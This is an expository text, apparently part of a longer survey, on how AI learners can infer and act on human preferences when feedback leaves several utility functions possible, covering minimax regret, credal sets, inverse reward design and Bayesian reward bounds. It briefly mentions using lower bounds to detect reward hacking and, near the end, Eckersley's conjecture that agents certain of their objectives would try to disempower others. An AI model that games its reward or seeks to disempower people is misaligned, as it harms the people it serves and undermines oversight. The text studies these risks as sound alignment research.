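Knowing the human's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, since the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In another example, some functions that fit the feedback lead to policies even worse than the uncorrected learner's.

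Lang and colleagues also prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred values that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be very large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity. Finding out what evaluators believe is harder. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what they expect about the few features that matter to them.

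### What predictive checks miss

One safeguard is to set aside some of the answers and compare them with the model's predictions. This check can catch a person who clicks at random, and with enough varied data it will reveal any feedback model whose smallest divergence is above zero. Passing it guarantees good predictions for questions like the ones tested.

The check can't detect a wrong model that fits perfectly. Skalse and Abate include this case in their definition, which requires that for anything the person might do, some reward function would produce that behavior under the learner's model. The annotator, the evaluator with a partial view and the anonymous population with three types of reader all pass the check. Bou and colleagues suggest treating a widening posterior as a warning, but that doesn't help either, because the annotator's answers don't conflict with one another.

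A better experiment would change something whose value is known. The researchers could pad a reply with one unit of repeated text and ask the annotator to compare it with the original. She would choose the padded version 62 per cent of the time. This would show a bias only if we assume that repeated text has no value to her. That assumption comes from outside the data, like the normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It seems safe here, and a few such assumptions may help more than thousands of extra comparisons.

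### Several feedback models instead of one

When it is unclear how much length sways the annotator, a learner can keep a set of feedback models. Let *b* be the part of the length weight that comes from bias, and suppose *b* could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If her choices imply a total weight of 0.5, the weight in her utilities is 0.5 − *b*, which also ranges from 0 to 0.5. More answers won't shrink this identified set, and it is guaranteed to contain her true utility weight only if the set of feedback models includes the right one. If her real bias were 0.7, her true weight would be −0.2, a slight dislike of length. The learner would exclude that value, and more answers wouldn't reveal the error.

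Sometimes the data contradict the assumptions. Suppose the learner assumes that length never biases a person's judgement and that she never values length for its own sake. Together, these assumptions imply a length weight of zero or less, so if the weight in the data is 0.5, no candidates remain. Economists call such assumptions refutable. The learner has to give up one of them, and the result depends on which. If it allows just enough bias to fit the data, it concludes that she values length at 0. If it keeps the assumption of no bias, it concludes that she values length at 0.5.

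*Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (Liao, 2024) gives a systematic way to relax an assumption. The researcher chooses the assumption, defines a measure of how far it fails, and specifies a distribution for that measure. The set of priors contains every prior that agrees with this distribution and satisfies the other assumptions. As in Giacomini and Kitagawa's method, the researcher updates each prior and reports the set of posterior means and a robust credible region.

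Suppose the annotator judges replies on two topics, and her choices show a length weight of 0.5 on both. The learner now allows for bias. It assumes that her bias averages 0.75 across the two topics, but assumes nothing about how the bias is divided between them. If she never values length for its own sake, her bias on each topic is at least 0.5, and the average then limits it to at most 1. Her true weight on length is therefore between −0.5 and 0 on each topic. A single prior would also have to specify how likely each division of the bias is.

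Giacomini and Kitagawa use a single prior only for what the data can revise. Liao also fixes a distribution that the data can't revise, and acknowledges that this choice affects the final range however much data there is. If the learner had put the average bias at 0.5, the range would have shrunk to exactly 0. Liao's main application estimates a treatment effect, the return to college education. Applied to preferences, the method would give a range for the utilities themselves, but it would be only as reliable as the assumptions that were kept and the guess about how badly the relaxed one fails.

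### Credal sets for a truth outside every hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses the problem that the world is too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen if the agent follows a given policy. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, can instead give a credal set, or set of distributions, which in this theory must include its boundary and all mixtures of its members. A law can leave out most details and still be true, as long as the real distribution is in the set.

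For example, a law might be that an annotator picks the longer of two equally good replies with probability at least 0.6, whatever has happened before. Her choices may also depend on her mood, the time of day and other things that no hypothesis describes, but the law is true as long as that probability never falls below 0.6.

The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the credal set. If it has to guess her next answer and loses 1 for a wrong guess, guessing "longer" has an expected loss of at most 0.4, while guessing "shorter" could have an expected loss of 1, so it guesses "longer". An agent with several laws can put a prior over them and learn which ones hold. If the class of laws is countable and learnable, an optimal agent whose prior gives each law nonzero probability learns to do nearly as well as the best policy for the true law, judged by the worst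 case that law allows.

This guarantee holds under a kind of error that makes ordinary Bayesian learning fail, but it concerns worst-case loss, and someone has to specify the loss. In the guessing game, the agent can observe its losses. If the loss were the value the annotator misses out on, the laws would also have to specify how her answers relate to what she values. A law that allows her weight on length to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5 remains true after any number of answers. The agent would then refuse the reply that is one unit worse and three units longer, because the change could lose a full unit of value. Refusing is right for this annotator, but the agent does so out of caution and still doesn't know whether she values length.

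## Acting when several utility functions remain

More answers could never narrow the annotator's weight on length to less than the range from 0 to 0.5, but some choices are the same across that whole range. Swapping a reply for one that is one unit worse and one unit longer is worth between −1 and −0.5 to her, so it is a loss under every candidate utility function. If the new reply is three units longer, as in the earlier example, the swap is a gain under some candidates and a loss under others. Narrowing the set of candidates further helps only if it resolves a conflict like this one. If the feedback can't resolve it, the learner needs a rule for choosing under several utility functions.

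Brown and colleagues also separate good behaviour from a correct reward function in their work on value alignment verification. They call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, as measured by the person's reward function. An agent can meet this standard while pursuing a reward function quite different from the person's.

### Four rules and three options

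Four rules are common:

- **Expected utility under one mixture:** give each candidate a probability and choose the option with the highest average utility.
- **Worst-case maximisation:** choose the option whose lowest utility under any candidate is highest. With a credal set, compare lower expectations instead.
- **Minimax regret:** calculate each option's regret, or shortfall from the best option, under every candidate. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
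- **E-admissibility:** keep every option that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set.

Suppose there are two candidates and three options:

| Option | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | Average, even mixture | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Worst-case maximisation and minimax regret both select c, but c does not maximise expected utility under any mixture of the two candidates. If *u*₁ has probability *p*, a averages 10*p* and b averages 10(1 − *p*), and one of these is always at least 5. Option c is therefore not E-admissible. Tossing a fair coin between a and b gives an expected utility of 5 under both candidates, so a learner that may randomise would prefer the coin toss to c under the two cautious rules as well.

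Multiplying every score under *u*₁ by 10 doesn't change the preferences that *u*₁ describes, but the largest regrets become 10 for a, 100 for b and 60 for c, so minimax regret switches to a. Worst-case maximisation still selects c, but only because multiplication leaves the zeros unchanged. Subtracting 10 from every original score under *u*₁ instead makes the lowest utilities 0 for a, −10 for b and −6 for c, so worst-case maximisation also selects a. This shift doesn't affect regrets, because they are differences between scores under the same utility function.

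Like averaging over Dewey's pool, worst-case maximisation and minimax regret need a common scale for the candidates, which a person's choices don't determine. But an option that is best under every candidate has zero regret on any scale. And if the credal set contains every mixture, rescaling a candidate doesn't change which options are E-admissible, because each mixture on the old scale ranks the options the same way as some mixture on the new one. In this example, E-admissibility leaves both a and b, so the learner still has to choose between them.

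### Asking only what could change the decision

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, used minimax regret to decide what to ask as well as what to recommend. Their system knows which products or configurations are possible and has upper and lower bounds on the user's utilities. If each option has its own independent bounds, the most she could lose by taking *x* instead of *x′* is

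upper bound on *u*(*x′*) − lower bound on *u*(*x*)

The maximum regret of *x* is the largest of these losses over all *x′*, or zero if none is positive. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, five options have maximum regrets of 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15, so the system recommends the one with 7. If the bounds are right, she loses at most 7, whatever her true utilities are. They point out that a ranking of the options alone couldn't give this guarantee.

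If the guarantee isn't good enough, the system asks questions such as "Is this flat worth at least 65 to you?" It can put them as gambles, like the one that measured the utility of tea. Suppose there are three flats, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Flat | Bounds at the start | Maximum regret | Bounds after two answers | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 to 80 | 25 | 70 to 80 | 0 |
| B | 45 to 85 | 35 | 45 to 65 | 35 |
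| C | 0 to 50 | 85 | 0 to 50 | 80 |

Flat C has the widest range, but a question about it would be wasted because C can't be the best flat. Under the "current solution" strategy, the system considers only the option with the smallest maximum regret, here A, and its strongest rival, here B. It asks about B, which has the wider range. If B is worth less than 65, the maximum regret of A falls from 25 to 5. If B is worth at least 65, the system can recommend it with a maximum regret of 15. If she says no to this question and then says that A is worth at least 70, the system has proved that A is best, although the three ranges still have 73 per cent of their original total length.

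*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extended the method to tasks with many steps. The learner weights the uncertainty about each reward by how often the recommended policy, or its strongest rival, would collect it. In tests on 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, the learner found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and brought the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100. The reward ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length. A learner that always halved the widest range shrank the total to 15.6 per cent, yet its regret fell more slowly. This is strong evidence that how much the candidate set shrinks is a poor measure of progress towards a good decision.

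In a larger test, they used the method to allocate computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the learner asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action. When they chose policies and questions by worst-case value instead, the questions covered 68 per cent of the combinations and the results were worse.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it looks only one question ahead, and *UCP-Networks* (2013) notes that such a strategy can miss a series of questions that reduces regret only when all of them are asked. For example, if two rival flats could both be worth 85, lowering the bound on one doesn't reduce the maximum regret of A. The second weakness is more serious. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) objects that these methods assume perfect answers and can't handle contradictory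 ones. If flat B is worth 85 and flat A 70, but the person misreads the question about B, the system will declare A optimal and she will end up with a flat worth 15 less to her.

### A robot that meets lava for the first time

People who write reward functions can leave things out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training environment contains no lava, so training doesn't test whether her reward function treats lava sensibly, but the robot is later used in an environment that does contain it.

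Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice writes as evidence about what she wants, rather than as an exact statement of it. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the feedback model assumes she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she values in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, her reward function provides no evidence about the weight on lava, so the posterior for that weight equals the prior.

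The robot's next action depends on its decision rule. Suppose that each step adds −1 to the utility and that crossing a square of lava adds −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. A short path takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a dirt path takes 10 steps.

| Path | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with lava | −26 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
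| Long, on dirt | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explains that maximising expected reward under a posterior is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function. Here the mean weight on lava is zero, so the robot behaves as if it knew that lava was harmless. A robot that maximises worst-case reward takes the dirt path.

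In the experiments, combining the posterior with risk-averse planning led the robot to avoid lava, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to reason from raw observations. The experiments used small simulated grids, and the method does not guarantee that a robot will recognise every new danger. The same caution would also keep the robot away from a new kind of terrain that Alice would have liked.

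Risk-averse planning also needs a reference point, because shifting one candidate's rewards can change which candidate is the worst case. One version listed in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares each state's reward with that of some baseline features, which makes the choice of baseline another assumption.

### Lower bounds on how well a policy performs

A learner can also judge a policy by how well it does under most of the posterior, a criterion between the average and the worst case. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) does this for Atari video games. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns from demonstrations and from judgements about which of two demonstrations is better, without seeing the game's score. It uses the Bradley-Terry model for these judgements.

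Earlier Bayesian methods had to find an optimal policy for every reward function they evaluated, which can take hours or days in a video game. Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to compress the game's images into a short list of features, then keeps the network fixed and learns only the weights on those features. It adds up the features of each demonstration once, so checking a new set of weights takes little more than a few multiplications. An ordinary laptop can draw 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes.

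The aim is a lower bound *L* for a given policy such that

P(the policy's total under the true reward ≥ *L*) ≥ 1 − δ

For δ = 0.05, we calculate the policy's total reward under each sampled reward function and take the value that 95 per cent of the totals exceed as a lower bound. The researchers used such bounds to rank policies by risk and to detect reward hacking. The policies they trained performed as well as or better than those from leading methods that learn a single reward function.

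Bounds like these show when the comparisons have left some combination of weights undetermined, even if the determinant has shrunk. In the earlier example with two weights, about 500 comparisons determined the sum of the weights on freedom from insults and brevity, but not the difference between them. A policy that adds one unit of each feature has a 95 per cent lower bound of about 0.83. A policy that adds a unit of freedom from insults and removes a unit of brevity has a lower bound of −2.3, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't raise it.

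The bound is reliable only if the posterior is accurate. The mean-field approximation from that example would give the second policy a bound of −0.23, but if the person cared only about brevity, with a weight of 1, the policy's true total would be −1. The guarantee also fails if the feedback model is wrong or the features omit something that matters to her.

### Averaging over the feasible set

When demonstrations leave a feasible set of reward functions, those functions may have different optimal policies in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they choose. Some use an arbitrary function from the set, in the hope that it is close to the true one. Others minimise the largest regret, and others the average regret.

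The largest regret is infinite unless the set of reward functions is bounded. If a reward function explains the demonstrations, so does the same function multiplied by a thousand, which makes the regret a thousand times larger. Researchers often restrict each reward to between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli argue that nobody knows what bias this restriction introduces. Minimising the largest regret is also computationally hard in general.

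Averaging over the remaining utility functions requires a weight for each one. The usual choice, a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others. Suppose a person can go left, which ends the task, or go right and then choose between up and down. If only the three endings carry rewards, and these are independent and uniform, each ending is equally likely to be the best. The learner therefore assigns a probability of two thirds to her going right before it has observed any of her behaviour.

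Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one under which every policy is equally likely. They derive a formula for the centroid, the average of the reward functions in a bounded part of the feasible set. Planning with the centroid minimises the average regret because a policy's value is linear in the reward, and the value of the best policy under each reward function doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks. They also prove that an algorithm can estimate the centroid efficiently from recorded demonstrations alone.

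The guarantee covers the centroid, not the person's true reward function, so she may still lose a lot in the new environment. Spreading probability evenly over policies rather than rewards is also debatable. If we split "left" into two identical actions, more policies go left, so an even spread makes going left more likely. The choice between dollars per hour and hours per dollar raised the same problem in the traveller example. Averaging over the feasible set seems a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it still requires a prior.

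### Picking a good reply without learning what makes it good

A learner that only has to find one acceptable option may need to know very little about the utility function. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) gives a theory of this case. A language model writes *k* replies to a prompt, and the learner selects one without retraining the model. Each reply is either good or bad. The learner doesn't know the reward function, only a class of functions that contains it, and it has training data showing which replies to earlier prompts were good.

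They assume that each reply has at least a probability γ of being good. A set of (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) replies then contains at least one good reply with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For example, if a fifth of replies are good, a learner choosing from 15 has at least a 95 per cent chance of having a good one among them.

The alignment dimension of the class determines whether the learner can find the good one. This dimension is defined using lists of prompts with two replies each. It is the length of the longest list for which, no matter which reply in each pair is marked good and which bad, some reward function in the class agrees with all the marks. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if the dimension is finite. Their algorithm learns to compare two replies and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

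A learner may need to know very little about the reward function to act well. For example, suppose a reply is good if it is short enough, but the limit is unknown and can differ arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. The class of reward functions is enormous, and no finite amount of training data would reveal all the limits. But whenever a longer reply is good, a shorter reply to the same prompt is good too. So no two replies can be good and bad respectively under one reward function and the reverse under another, which means the dimension is zero. The learner can pick the shortest reply.

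Good-or-bad rewards also avoid the problem of scale, because every candidate uses the same two values. The theory fits tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. It doesn't yet cover wrong labels, degrees of quality or a true reward function outside the class.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Worst-case maximisation can sacrifice a large gain under one utility function for a tiny gain under another. Suppose one option scores 10 under *u*₁ and 0 under *u*₂, while another scores 1 and 0.1. Worst-case maximisation selects the second option, which scores 0.1 more than the first if *u*₂ is right but 9 less if *u*₁ is. Minimax regret selects the first. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would do better under that same function.

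Critics also consider minimax regret too cautious, and argue that a decision maker might as well form a prior. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good priors over the utilities of many different users are hard to construct, while bounds are easier to obtain. The maximum regret also limits the expected loss under any distribution over the candidates. They add that clients who buy through automated systems object to the risk of missing a better deal, even when that risk is low. Their main reply is that a few good questions usually make the regret small, so the pessimism does little harm. This is convincing while the learner can still ask useful questions, but not once only an identified set remains.

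Minimax regret is also odd in that an option the learner doesn't choose can affect its decision, as Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. If we add a fourth option, d, that scores −5 and 17, the largest regrets become 17 for a, 10 for b, 13 for c and 15 for d, so the learner switches from c to b.

The learner can still follow the cautious rule when the set of candidate reward functions is large, but the rule then protects the person least. If the set contains both a reward function and its reversal, as it does when the planner is completely unknown, every policy risks at least half the largest possible regret.

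*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent that uses a worst-case rule over credal sets. The agent is based on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers a vast range of computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some of its hypotheses about the environment predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. Researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it can equally represent ignorance about how the history continues. The credal set then contains every distribution that assigns the missing probability to some continuation. They calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility across the set.

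The two interpretations can lead to different actions. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* is weighted by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. If the missing probability means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance and every reward is either 1 or 2, even the worst continuation gives 1 per step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

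The agent has a fixed utility function from the start, so it is ignorant about histories rather than human values. Its worst-case rule has a computational advantage, because for suitable utility functions a program can approximate the resulting values from below. But Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

### Objectives that stay uncertain

All these methods treat the remaining uncertainty as something to work around. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that the objective should keep this uncertainty in high-stakes decisions. He starts from theorems in population ethics, which show that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies certain principles that most people find compelling. One principle is that improving everyone's life and adding more people with good lives doesn't make things worse.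 Another is that some population with equal, very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Together with two principles about equality, these lead to a cycle in which each population is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

Eckersley argues that learning from feedback doesn't remove the conflict, because a complete learned ranking must still violate one of the principles. One of the two alternatives he considers is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would imply its answer.

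The other alternative is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the *n* comparisons in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/*n* or more. With four comparisons, no distribution can keep all four probabilities below 25 per cent.

Eckersley admits that a partial order can leave an agent "torn and unable to act". It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but he considers none of these ideal. The problem grows with the number of candidates if the agent ranks two options only when all the candidates agree. Even the two utility functions in the first example disagree about every pair of a, b and c. Doing nothing also has consequences, which some candidates may rank worst of all. If the agent has probabilities for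 the candidates, it could take the option most likely to be best when that option leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

One could respond to the theorems by giving up one of the principles. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to give up. That is a good reason for caution in a system that allocates medical resources, but a weaker one in a system that helps someone choose a flat, because that person's preferences may contain no cycle.

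He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim, and the second seems doubtful as it stands. An agent that maximises expected utility under a fixed mixture acts exactly like one that is certain of the average utility function, as the robot did when it crossed the lava. Uncertainty can restrain an agent that expects to learn more, or one whose decision rule responds to disagreement among the candidates, for example by having it ask a person before it acts.
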